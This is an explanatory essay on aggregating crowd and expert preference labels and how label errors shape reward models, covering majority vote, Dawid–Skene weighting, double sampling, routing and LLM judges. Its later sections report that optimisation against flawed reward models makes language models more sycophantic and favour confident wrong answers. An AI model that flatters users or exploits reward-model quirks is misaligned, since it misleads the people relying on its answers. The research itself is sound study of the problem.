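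Experts can also be biased in the opposite direction from lay people. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich compared verdicts on what "you" should do with verdicts on what someone else should do. The change in wording shifted philosophers' and lay people's verdicts by about the same amount but in opposite directions, so it changed the difference between the groups by about twice as much as it moved either one.

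Developers who hire experts therefore need the same precautions they use with crowd raters. If two experts judge the same items in the same order, an early item may influence both in the same way, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. Giving each expert a different random order removes that shared influence, although each verdict may still depend on what the expert read just before it.

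## How labels are combined, and when combining fails

When three of five raters prefer answer A and two prefer answer B, how the developer should combine their votes depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have: extending the designers' judgment, giving evidence, or holding authority as representatives of the public. Coyne argues that each role needs its own rule for combining votes, and that evidence about a fact needs different treatment from evidence about what a community thinks.

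| What the label is for | Coyne's example | How to combine the votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extending the designers' judgment | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | One verdict, which the designers may overrule |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about a community's standards | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | The percentage on each side |
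| Authority | Should the model take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | Majority rule as a starting point |

Suppose five raters vote three to two for answer A over answer B on a question about dosage. If each rater is right 70% of the time and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the chance that A is correct is 70%, because the two votes for B cancel two of the votes for A. If the question is instead about offence and the raters are a sample of the public, the same vote gives a rough estimate that 60% of people side with A, and a developer who records only "A" loses that estimate.

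Authority is harder to express as a formula. Coyne notes that majority rule has more force when the same people vote on many questions, because those who lose one vote may win the next. But a group that makes up 30% of the raters and always votes together will lose whenever the rest unite against it. Whether that is fair is a moral question that we can't answer by measuring accuracy.

Coyne advises splitting a comparison into separate qualities and giving each its own raters and rule. Pharmacists could judge whether an answer about a drug is right, while the designers decide how formal it should sound. Coyne doesn't say how much each quality should count towards the final score, so the developer would still have to decide that.

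### Majority vote

The usual argument for majority vote is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. With five independent raters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. Majority vote lowers accuracy when each rater is wrong more often than not. If the five raters are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

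The same crowd can be above that line on some items and below it on others. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on four items in five, but only 30% of the time on the fifth, where the wrong answer looks better. Their average accuracy is 62%. The table compares them with raters who are right 62% of the time on every item.

| Raters per item | Majority right, 62% on every item | Majority right, 70% on most items and 30% on the rest |
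| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 5 | 72% | 70% |
| 25 | 89% | 79% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% |

Adding raters raises the mixed crowd's accuracy towards 80% but no further, because the majority vote of a large crowd is right on nearly all of the ordinary items and wrong on nearly all of the misleading ones. With five raters, the two crowds are almost impossible to tell apart. A developer who tested a few labels per item and saw accuracy rise from 62% to 70% might reasonably, but wrongly, expect it to keep rising past 80%.

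Some recent measurements of this problem come from language models that work as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The gold label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the most common answer among 100 people. Kohli then used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth:

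$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, that model's counterpart scored 84.2% and the whole panel scored 77.7%.

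Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which makes people look much more independent than models. But the comparison overstates their independence because the gold label was the most common human answer, so a mistake that most people share counts as correct and never appears as a correlated error.

The formula can also make a panel look more reliable than it is. In the mixed crowd above, the correlation between two raters' errors is only about 0.11, because they share a weakness on a fifth of the items. Even with that low average correlation, the majority can be wrong on almost every one of those items.

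### Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy

Majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. A developer with gold labels can measure each rater's accuracy and weight the votes accordingly. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate accuracy without gold labels. They were writing about patient records, where the true answer may never be available. Their algorithm works like this:

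1. Give every item a provisional label, such as the majority's choice.
2. Compare each rater's votes with the provisional labels to estimate how often that rater makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate how likely each label is, so that votes from reliable raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For two options, step 3 adds up the evidence from each rater's vote *v<sub>j</sub>*:

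$$\log\frac{P(A \mid \text{votes})}{P(B \mid \text{votes})} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \sum_j \log\frac{P(v_j \mid A)}{P(v_j \mid B)}$$

If a rater is equally accurate whichever option is right, their vote has a weight of log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), where *a* is their accuracy. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one 90% rater narrowly outweighs five 60% raters.

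The algorithm can also handle raters whose mistakes lean towards one label. If someone calls nearly everything harmful, it gives little weight to their "harmful" votes and a lot to their rare "harmless" ones. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested this in a simulation with three labels per item. When errors depended on the true label, the algorithm recovered the correct label 88.1% of the time, against 79.4% for majority vote. This advantage is smaller for preference labels, because "A" and "B" are only positions on a screen. Estimating a separate error rate for each label would reveal a rater who favours the left-hand answer, but not one who favours the longer answer when it appears equally often on each side.

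*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), a review of these methods, explains that the sum in step 3 is valid only if raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. In the following example, they aren't. Four crowd raters and one expert, who is always right, judge 100 comparisons. On 80 of them, each crowd rater is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. On the other 20, the wrong answer is longer and all four crowd raters choose it.

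The majority gets nearly all of the 80 right and all of the 20 wrong. The algorithm uses the majority's answers as provisional labels, then estimates each rater's accuracy against them.

| | True accuracy | Match with the provisional labels | Weight of each vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each crowd rater | 72% | 92% | 2.5 |
| Expert | 100% | 80% | 1.4 |

The expert now appears to be the least accurate of the five raters, because the algorithm counts their correct answers on the 20 misleading comparisons as mistakes. When it recalculates the labels for these comparisons, the crowd's votes have a total weight of 9.9 and the expert's vote has a weight of 1.4, so it gives the wrong answer a probability above 99.9%. Further rounds won't correct this, because the favoured labels don't change. Majority vote would have made the same 20 mistakes, but it would at least have recorded them as four-to-one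 votes.

*Snorkel* (2017) gives a formula in which the error rate of a majority vote falls quickly as raters are added, provided that their errors are independent and their average accuracy is above one half. The five raters in the example average 78%, but their errors aren't independent, so this guarantee doesn't rule out the 20 mistakes. Independence is much harder to check than average accuracy when the right answers aren't known.

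Gold labels would correct the weights. If the developer knew that each crowd rater was right 72% of the time and the expert 99%, the expert's vote would outweigh the other four combined (a weight of 4.6 against 3.8). But this helps only where an expert has voted. If all four crowd raters wrongly choose the longer answer and nobody else looks at the pair, no sensible weights will produce the right label. Kohli found something close to this with the nine models. Weighting them by their accuracy on gold labels raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to just 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene algorithm, which used no gold labels, lowered it to 70.7%, although it raised accuracy by nearly a percentage point on another dataset.

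Newer methods can have the same blind spot. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) combined simulated preference labels about the movements of virtual robots, using patterns of agreement to estimate which raters were reliable. The method usually beat majority vote, especially when raters varied widely in accuracy. It assumes that errors are independent and that most raters share the right goal. It can also pick out a small group that consistently dissents. Earlier work that the method builds on treated such a group as a "cartel" trying to steer the result, but a few pharmacists among many crowd raters would produce the same pattern. The statistics can reveal such a group, but someone has to look at its answers to find out whether it is confused, has different tastes or knows more.

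### The "surprisingly popular" answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) found a way to select a well-informed minority's answer without identifying its members beforehand. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large and famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Giving more weight to confident people didn't help, because people who answered yes and no were about equally confident.

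The researchers also asked what share of other people would agree. Those who said yes, Philadelphia is the capital, expected almost everyone to say the same. Those who said no expected to be in the minority, presumably because they knew how tempting the wrong answer was. The rule is to choose whichever answer gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% would if it were. People who don't know which is true will predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. Because Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual yes vote is 60%, which is lower than predicted, so "no" is surprisingly popular and is chosen.

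Suppose 70% of raters prefer B, a fluent but wrong medical answer, and the other 30% know enough to choose A. Whether the rule selects A depends on what each group expects.

| B's share, as expected by those who chose B | B's share, as expected by those who chose A | Average prediction | Actual vote for B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 65% | 82.5% | 70% | A |
| 60% | 65% | 61.5% | 70% | B |
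| 90% | 20% | 69% | 70% | B |

In the first row, the minority wins because the majority overestimates its own popularity and the minority knows it will be outvoted. In the second row, the people who chose B are unsure what others will choose. In the third, the informed raters forget that most people lack their knowledge, so they expect nearly everyone to choose A.

Across 490 questions about geography, trivia, skin lesions and art prices, Prelec and colleagues found that the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. The general knowledge study was the only one that used Mechanical Turk workers, and their predictions mostly fell between 40% and 60%, so the rule had few chances to overturn a vote. This is discouraging for crowd labels, but the questions also differed, so the workers may not have caused the smaller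 reduction.

The art study shows that the rule can help even a panel of professionals. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 artwork was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel voted that way only 10% of the time. Everyone knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge repeatedly. The rule corrected this by accepting a high price when about a quarter of the panel voted for it. However, it can't supply knowledge that nobody has. *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018) reports that 14 of the 20 professionals could tell cheaper works from more expensive ones better than chance, compared with 5 of the 20 laypeople.

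Preference data usually has too few votes per comparison for this rule. Suppose four of five raters correctly choose B and predict that 90% of people will agree, while the fifth clicks A by mistake and predicts an even split. The average prediction for B is 82% but its actual vote is 80%, so one mistaken click makes the rule choose A. The rule also makes little sense for matters of taste. If 30% of people like terse answers and everyone expected 20%, the rule favors terse answers as surprisingly popular even though most people don't want them.

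### Weighting to a population

When the people who answer a poll differ from the public, survey researchers usually give more weight to groups that are underrepresented in the sample. Developers can do the same with raters if the label is meant to show what a population thinks.

Suppose 70% of a project's raters are under 35, compared with 30% of the population it wants to represent. Among raters under 35, 80% prefer the more casual of two answers, compared with 40% of older raters. The casual answer gets 68% of the raw vote. Weighting the votes to match the population reduces its share to 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40%, or 52%, which is nearly a tie.

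After this correction, the 30 older raters out of 100 carry 70% of the weight, so any quirks in that small group have a large effect. The weighted figure is about as precise as one from 57 raters chosen in the right proportions. The correction also assumes that older people who take paid online work resemble other older people, which weighting by age can't test.

Weighting raters to match a population suits questions about a community's standards, and perhaps questions on which raters have authority. On a question of fact, it would make the labels reflect that population's mistakes more closely. For example, a sample that mirrors the public will contain very few pharmacists, and their votes on a drug interaction will count no more than anyone else's.

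### Correcting the crowd with a sample of expert labels

Another survey technique, double sampling, combines a cheap measurement of everything with an expensive measurement of a few items. In a labelling project, crowd raters would judge every comparison and experts would judge a random subset of the same comparisons. The average difference between the two sets of labels on that subset estimates the crowd's bias, and the developer adds it to the crowd's overall result:

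$$\text{estimate} = \text{crowd average on all items} + \text{average of (expert} - \text{crowd) on the subset}$$

Say a developer wants to know how often experts would prefer a new model's answers to an old model's. The crowd prefers the new model in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. In a random sample of 200 of these, the crowd prefers it 59% of the time and experts prefer it 49% of the time. Subtracting this 10-point gap from the crowd's 60% gives a corrected estimate of 50%.

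Expert labels are worth paying for because buying more crowd labels can't reduce the crowd's bias. The expected squared error of an estimate is its bias squared plus its variance. A bias of 10 percentage points adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the error regardless of the number of crowd labels. If experts are evenly divided, an estimate from 200 expert labels has no bias and a variance of 0.25/200, or 0.00125. With 25 expert labels, the variance is 0.01, so the expected squared error is the same as with an unlimited number of crowd labels.

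| Labels used | Expected squared error | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 crowd | 0.0100 | 10 points |
| 200 expert | 0.00125 | 3.5 points |
| Both, when expert and crowd differ on 20% of items | 0.00097 | 3.1 points |
| Both, when expert and crowd differ on 10% of items | 0.00047 | 2.2 points |

In the last two rows, adding the crowd's labels gives a more precise estimate than using the experts' labels alone, because the crowd's labels capture much of the variation between comparisons. If the two groups disagreed on more than about 26% of items, this simple correction would add noise and make the estimate less precise than one from the experts' labels alone.

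A 10-point bias is also larger than any Jha found in MultiPref, where switching from crowd to expert labels moved each model's win rate by less than three points. A two-point bias adds 0.0004 to the squared error. If experts and crowd raters differed on 20% of items, a correction based on 200 expert labels would have a variance of about 0.001, so the uncorrected crowd figure would be more accurate on average. The two errors would be equal at about 500 expert labels. Double sampling helps when the bias is large, which developers have reason to expect mainly on specialist subjects or where one model's answers are consistently longer or more confident.

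Language models could replace the crowd in this design at much lower cost, but they wouldn't remove the need for experts. Kohli cites a proof by Florian Dorner and others (2025) that when a model judges another model at least as capable as itself, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

A more basic limit for training is that the method corrects an average, while a reward model needs a label for each comparison. Knowing that the crowd overrates the new model by 10 points doesn't show which of the 10,000 labels to change. A developer could estimate the bias separately for different kinds of comparison, such as medical questions on which the answers differ greatly in length. If the crowd were wrong on most of those, the developer could discard its labels for that group or ask experts to redo them.

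### Sending selected items to experts

Choosing which items go to experts is called routing. The obvious approach is to send the items on which crowd raters disagree, which works well when disagreement is a sign of difficulty. In Kohli's panel, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 9% of them. On the other 681, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. Experts could have corrected about 90% of the panel's errors by reviewing every disputed item, but that was two-thirds of the data, and they would have missed the 29 errors on the unanimous items.

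Sending only disputed items to an expert works much less well when raters rely on the same surface cue. In the earlier example with four crowd raters and 20 misleading comparisons, the raters would disagree on about 28 of the ordinary comparisons, and a majority vote would get most of those right or leave them tied. The raters would be unanimous on all 20 misleading comparisons. A developer would therefore use about 28 expert labels without finding any of the shared errors.

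Asking more crowd raters to confirm a label doesn't solve this. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks whether reviewers might agree because the label is correct or because they share a bias. Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being correct, a 20% chance of being wrong in a way that fools reviewers, and a 10% chance of being wrong in a way they usually notice. Reviewers approve the first two kinds of label 90% of the time and the third kind 20% of the time.

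| Reviews, all approving | Chance the label is correct | Chance if the reviews were independent evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 77% | 81% |
| 10 | 78% | 98% |

The first two approvals rule out most of the errors that reviewers can notice. Further approvals add no information, because from then on reviewers approve correct and deceptive labels equally often. A system that treats each approval as new evidence will still rate the label as almost certainly correct. Yang and colleagues propose a system that can accept a label, ask for another review, collect a new label, send the item for a final judgment or leave it unresolved. It weighs the cost of each step against the risk of accepting a mistake.

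In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, estimating correctness and bias jointly instead of separately reduced the combined penalty for errors and checking by about 5%. Planning several steps ahead instead of one reduced it by about 10%. These gains are modest, and the system's choices are optimal only if the developer already knows how common the bias is and how strongly it affects reviewers. The natural way to estimate both is to have someone without the bias check the answers on a set of items.

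So a developer probably needs to route items in more than one way. Medical and legal questions can go to specialists whether or not the crowd agrees. A random sample of unanimous labels should go to them too, because the developer can't otherwise measure how often unanimous raters are wrong. If 9% of unanimous labels were wrong, a sample of 100 would usually contain between 3 and 15 errors, which is enough to tell a serious problem from a negligible one. When estimating the crowd's average bias, the developer also has to keep this sample separate from items chosen because they looked difficult, since those items will exaggerate the bias.

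### Keeping the distribution of labels

A developer can also store every vote and choose a rule later, which matters most where people differ in their standards. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, each labelled by three people. Its results suggest that models trained on combined labels are overconfident on the posts where confidence is least justified. The paper hypothesizes that reward models may have the same fault, but it did not establish this, since it tested one boundary in one dataset with one family of models.

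With only three votes, the distribution is mostly noise. If the public is evenly divided about a post, three raters will split two to one in favour of "offensive" 37.5% of the time. If 90% of the public finds it offensive, they will still split that way 24% of the time. As the paper acknowledges, a two-to-one vote could easily come from a real division of opinion or from one person misreading the post. Estimating the public's view of a single item to within 10 percentage points takes nearly 100 raters. Few projects can afford that for every item, so a developer might collect many votes on a small set of contested ones.

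The distribution of ratings is also less useful for questions of fact. If 70% of crowd raters prefer an answer with a dangerous dosage, recording 70% instead of a clear win weakens the label, but it still ranks the dangerous answer higher.

Storing the votes is more useful if the developer also stores who cast them. A vote of three to two could mean that a mixed group is divided, or that three crowd raters disagree with two pharmacists. Chhan and colleagues note that existing public datasets for studying diverse preferences generally leave out rater identifiers. With identifiers, a developer can apply a different rule later or find the raters who always choose the longer answer. Jury learning, a proposal that Coyne discusses, also predicts how each rater would vote on a new item and lets the developer choose which people or groups sit on the jury, and in what proportions.

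## What reward models learn from the gap

However a developer combines raters' votes, training fits the reward model's scores to the resulting labels. Random errors in those labels mostly shrink the difference between the scores of better and worse outputs, but errors that raters share can lead the model to score the worse output higher.

### Random errors

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability *p*, and each label has a chance *e* of coming out the wrong way round because of a misreading or a stray click. A label then favours A if the rater preferred A and made no slip, or preferred B and did. The probability of this is

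$$(1 - e)p + e(1 - p) = e + (1 - 2e)p$$

If *p* is 75% and *e* is 20%, then 65% of the labels favour A, and the best-fitting difference between the scores falls from 1.10 to 0.62. Random errors move every probability towards 50%, but not past it as long as *e* is below 50%, so A keeps the higher score.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a similar result for whole rankings. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data, such as the rater's identity or a momentary mistake. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, a reward model trained on unlimited labels will rank the answers by their average value to the raters.

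Developers have a limited number of labels. When *p* is close to 50%, random errors shrink A's lead by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, so detecting it takes about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels. That is 2.4 times as many when 17.5% of labels are wrong, 4 times at 25% and 11 times at 35%. With a fixed labelling budget, these errors make the reward model score more answers wrongly, and optimisation tends to pick the ones scored too high. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) tested these three error rates with simulated raters. The lowest rate that caused over-optimisation was 25%. Over-optimisation here means that choosing the top-scoring answer from ever larger batches eventually makes the results worse.

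The training method affects how well a reward model handles noisy labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulated raters who made more mistakes on close pairs, with overall error rates from 5% to 38%. Models trained as classifiers consistently did better than standard Bradley–Terry reward models trained on the same labels.

### Errors that raters share

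Now suppose raters score an answer by its quality *q* plus a weight *w* times a surface cue *c*, such as a confident tone:

$$r = q + wc$$

The Bradley–Terry formula has no separate term for the cue, so the reward model learns the sum. Take a correct, hedged answer with quality 1 and cue 0, and a wrong, confident answer with quality 0 and cue 1. If the weight is 1.5, the correct answer scores 1 and the wrong one scores 1.5. Raters then prefer the wrong answer with probability

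$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.5 - 1)}} \approx 0.62$$

With 100 labels, the share favoring the wrong answer would usually fall between 53% and 72%. With 10,000, the range would narrow to between 61% and 63%, so the developer would only become more certain of the wrong preference. Even if 20% of labels were reversed at random on top of the raters' shared error, about 57% would still favor the wrong answer.

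Experts who gave tone no weight would prefer the correct answer 73% of the time. If a developer pools the experts' labels with the crowd's and doesn't record which group gave each label, the reward model learns from the average vote. With equal numbers of labels from each group, the wrong answer gets 45% of the votes and scores lower than the correct one. The wrong answer scores higher once the crowd supplies more than about 65% of the labels.

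A large enough difference in quality still outweighs the cue. If the correct answer had a quality of 2, it would score 2 and the wrong one would score 1.5.

The RM-Bench benchmark tests how far style can mislead a reward model by varying the style of correct and incorrect answers. The table shows how often three reward models preferred the correct answer. The figures come from Liu and colleagues, who built the third model as part of *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

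| Reward model | Style favours the correct answer | Similar style | Style favours the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

When style favoured the wrong answer, the first model did worse than chance. This weakness could come from crowd raters or from language models, which labelled much of the public preference data.

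The third model did much better despite being the smallest, and its training data had gone through more checking. In an earlier version of the project, Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave no improvement over the model they had started with, while adding checked data kept raising its scores. Scores rose further when they also trained on pairs the checks had rejected, with the winner and loser swapped. Swapping random labels would have gained nothing, so most of the rejected labels must have been wrong by the benchmarks' standards. The checks were designed to reject labels that conflicted with verified human judgments, which helps explain this result.

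### How optimisation selects for the cue

A reward model that scores wrong answers slightly higher than correct ones can produce a language model that gives wrong answers nearly every time. In best-of-*n* sampling, for example, the language model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 10% of the model's answers to a question are confident but wrong and score 1.5, while the rest are hedged but correct and score 1. The developer will keep a wrong answer whenever the batch contains at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>.

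| Answers in the batch | Chance that the chosen answer is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 16 | 81% |
| 64 | 99.9% |

The table would be the same if the weight on confidence were 1.01 instead of 1.5, because selection depends only on which score is higher. So raters who were almost evenly split would produce the same result as raters with a strong preference.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model is more gradual. At the optimum, it multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by *e* to the power 0.5/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. If 10% of answers are wrong to begin with, that share rises to 15% when β is 1 and to 94% when β is 0.1.

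Selection does less harm if the model can also write answers that are correct and confident, since these would score 2.5. If 1% of its answers were like this, a batch of 64 would contain at least one 47% of the time, and larger batches would make the chosen answer more likely to be correct. The cue is most dangerous when the model doesn't know the answer, or when the honest answer is uncertain.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. Let *g* be 1 for an answer with some unwanted feature and 0 for any other, and let *u* be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. If no two answers tie, best-of-*N* sampling changes the frequency of the feature by

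$$N \,\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\, u^{N-1}\right)$$

Because of the power of *N* − 1, selection strongly favors answers at the top of the ranking. With 16 answers, it makes an answer at the 99th percentile about 14 times as common and one at the 90th percentile about three times as common, while a median answer is almost never chosen. A feature's average score can therefore be a poor guide to whether selection will make that feature more common. Even if answers that correct the user score higher on average, a few flattering answers with very high scores can make flattery more common under strong selection.

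Shapira and colleagues tested this with prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-*N* sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

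The experiment supports the second half of their argument, that optimisation amplifies a preference already present in the scores. It gives less support to the first half, that the preference came from human raters, because nobody measured the preferences of the raters whose labels trained those reward models. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who label answers to their own prompts will favour agreement more than independent raters do, since they may believe the mistake in the prompt. They did not test this, but if they are right, it is another problem with using chatbot users as raters.

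### Reward models trained on different labels

Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models, each on 2,000 of OpenAI's summary comparisons, to see how much agreement between raters matters. One set of comparisons had the highest agreement, another had the lowest, a third reproduced the spread of agreement in the full data, and the fourth was a random sample. They compared the models' scores with the expert ratings in *SummEval*. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

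| Training comparisons | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model trained on low-agreement comparisons did worst on all four qualities. The formula for random errors predicts this, because labels on evenly split pairs contain little information. Gooding and Mansoor argue that training on comparisons with a range of agreement is better than training only on those with high agreement, since easy comparisons may teach a model only superficial signs of quality. The model trained on the full range was the most accurate at predicting held-out labels, and a small summarisation model trained with it produced summaries with the most word overlap with human-written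 ones.

The evidence for that second claim is weaker. The paper reports that the random sample had nearly the same distribution of agreement as the spread, yet the two models' correlations for consistency were 0.69 and 0.35. If two similar samples can differ by that much, most of the other differences in the bottom three rows could be due to chance. The experiment also provides little evidence about shared errors, because comparisons on which every rater made the same mistake would be in the high-agreement set.

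A direct test would be to train one reward model on expert labels and another on crowd labels for the same comparisons. Jha conjectures that such models would differ but did not train any. A similar comparison exists for a simpler task, marking the names of people, places and organisations in text. *Crowdsourcing Learning as Domain Adaptation* (2021) reports that adding the crowd's labels to the experts' improved the model when experts had labelled only 1% or 5% of the sentences. When experts had labelled 25% or more, adding the crowd's labels the same way made the model worse. A method that represented each rater separately benefited from the crowd's labels at every level of expert labelling.

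Names are easier to label than preferences, so the crossover point for reward models could be very different. A researcher could test this directly with MultiPref by training three reward models, each on one label per comparison. The first would use an expert's label, the second would use one crowd rater's, and the third would use another crowd rater's. The difference between the two crowd models would show how much variation to expect when the rater group stays the same.

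### LLM judges that agree with the crowd

Jha had three LLM judges (language models that stand in for raters) evaluate comparisons from MultiPref, with each pair shown in both orders. All three agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts. The first three columns of figures cover only the comparisons on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. The next column gives the crowd's advantage under the method Jha chose in advance, which keeps all the comparisons.

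| Judge | Matches experts | Matches crowd | Crowd's advantage | Crowd's advantage, all comparisons | Verdicts reversed by swapping order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points | 2.6 points | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points | 4.3 points | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points | 2.2 points | 23.7% |

Noisier expert labels could produce this pattern even if experts and crowd raters had identical preferences. Suppose a judge choosing between two options matches the shared preference 80% of the time. If 20% of the crowd's labels and 30% of the experts' are wrong at random, the judge would match 68% of the crowd's labels and 62% of the experts', so it would appear to favour the crowd by six points.

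Jha gives no disagreement rate for pairs of crowd raters, so we can't tell whether the experts' labels were noisier. How a study handles split votes could also matter. If it counts a split as a tie, the group that splits more often will have more ties, and a judge that usually picks a winner will match that group less often.

Jha first proposed noise as the explanation for the gap, then withdrew it. If noise were the cause, a better judge would show a larger gap. In the example above, a judge that matched the shared preference 90% of the time would favour the crowd by eight points. But the judge with the largest gap was the one that most often changed its verdict when the answers switched order, so Jha concluded that the prediction had failed.

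The withdrawal seems premature. In the formula, a better judge is one that matches human preferences more closely, which is different from giving consistent verdicts. On the comparisons in the first three columns, the judge with the largest gap also matched both groups most often, as the noise explanation predicts. The steady decline from 6.9 to 3.7 points disappears when all the comparisons are included. Three judges are too few to settle the matter.

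Another possibility is that the judges learned the crowd's preferences from their training data, which may have come largely from crowd raters. Jha suggests this but could not test it without knowing what data the developers had used. If this is right, a developer who replaces crowd raters with LLM judges will still be training on the crowd's preferences. A better test would be to collect more labels until the two groups' majority verdicts were equally repeatable, then check whether the judges still favoured the crowd.

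The format of the judge's reply mattered more than which group supplied the labels. When Jha changed the reply format, one judge gave the same verdict as before on only 47.2% of 500 comparisons.

### Training on disagreement

Several methods try to make better use of disagreement without asking who is right. They need no expert labels to run.

Standard reward models tend to pick a clear winner even when raters are divided. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict raters' combined helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, on a scale of 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 1.34 points when they strongly disagreed. An LLM judge had the same fault on MultiPref, naming a winner for 73.1% of the pairs raters agreed on and 73.8% of the pairs they didn't.

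Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, address this by changing the penalty that the reward model minimises. They require the winning answer to lead by a margin that depends on how much people agree. With *n* votes, of which *k* favour one answer, the margin is

$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}$$

A ten-to-nothing vote gives a margin of 1, seven to three gives 0.4, and an even split gives 0. Collecting ten human votes for every pair would have cost too much, so the votes were ten verdicts sampled from a language model. For 150 test pairs, three people then estimated how many users out of ten would prefer each answer.

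On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several acceptable answers, the margin raised the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 pairs with a single correct answer, the correlation barely changed (0.802 and 0.799). The improvement on the 106 pairs is small for a sample of that size, since a correlation of about 0.6 would have a standard error of about 0.06. Margins could also make a shared error worse, because if every rater chooses a confidently worded wrong answer, the method gives that label the largest possible margin.

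A reward model can instead learn a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed this method after working out how a standard reward model combines votes from people who want different things. With unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, the standard model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

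Suppose 60% of raters are crowd raters who rank a confident wrong answer first, a hedged correct one second and a vague one last. The other 40% are experts who rank the correct answer first, the vague one second and the wrong one last because it is dangerous.

| Answer | Share preferring it to each of the others | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, hedged | 40% over the wrong answer, 100% over the vague one | 70% |
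| Wrong, confident | 60% over the correct answer, 60% over the vague one | 60% |
| Vague | 0% over the correct answer, 40% over the wrong one | 20% |

The correct answer gets the highest score, even though most raters prefer the wrong answer to it. Without the vague answer in the data, the wrong answer would score highest. So which answer a reward model scores highest can depend on which other answers the developer included.

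Votes also don't record how much is at stake. An expert who rejects an answer because it could poison someone casts one vote, and so does a crowd rater who prefers that answer because the other one is dull. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover each answer's average value to raters from comparisons alone, however many there are.

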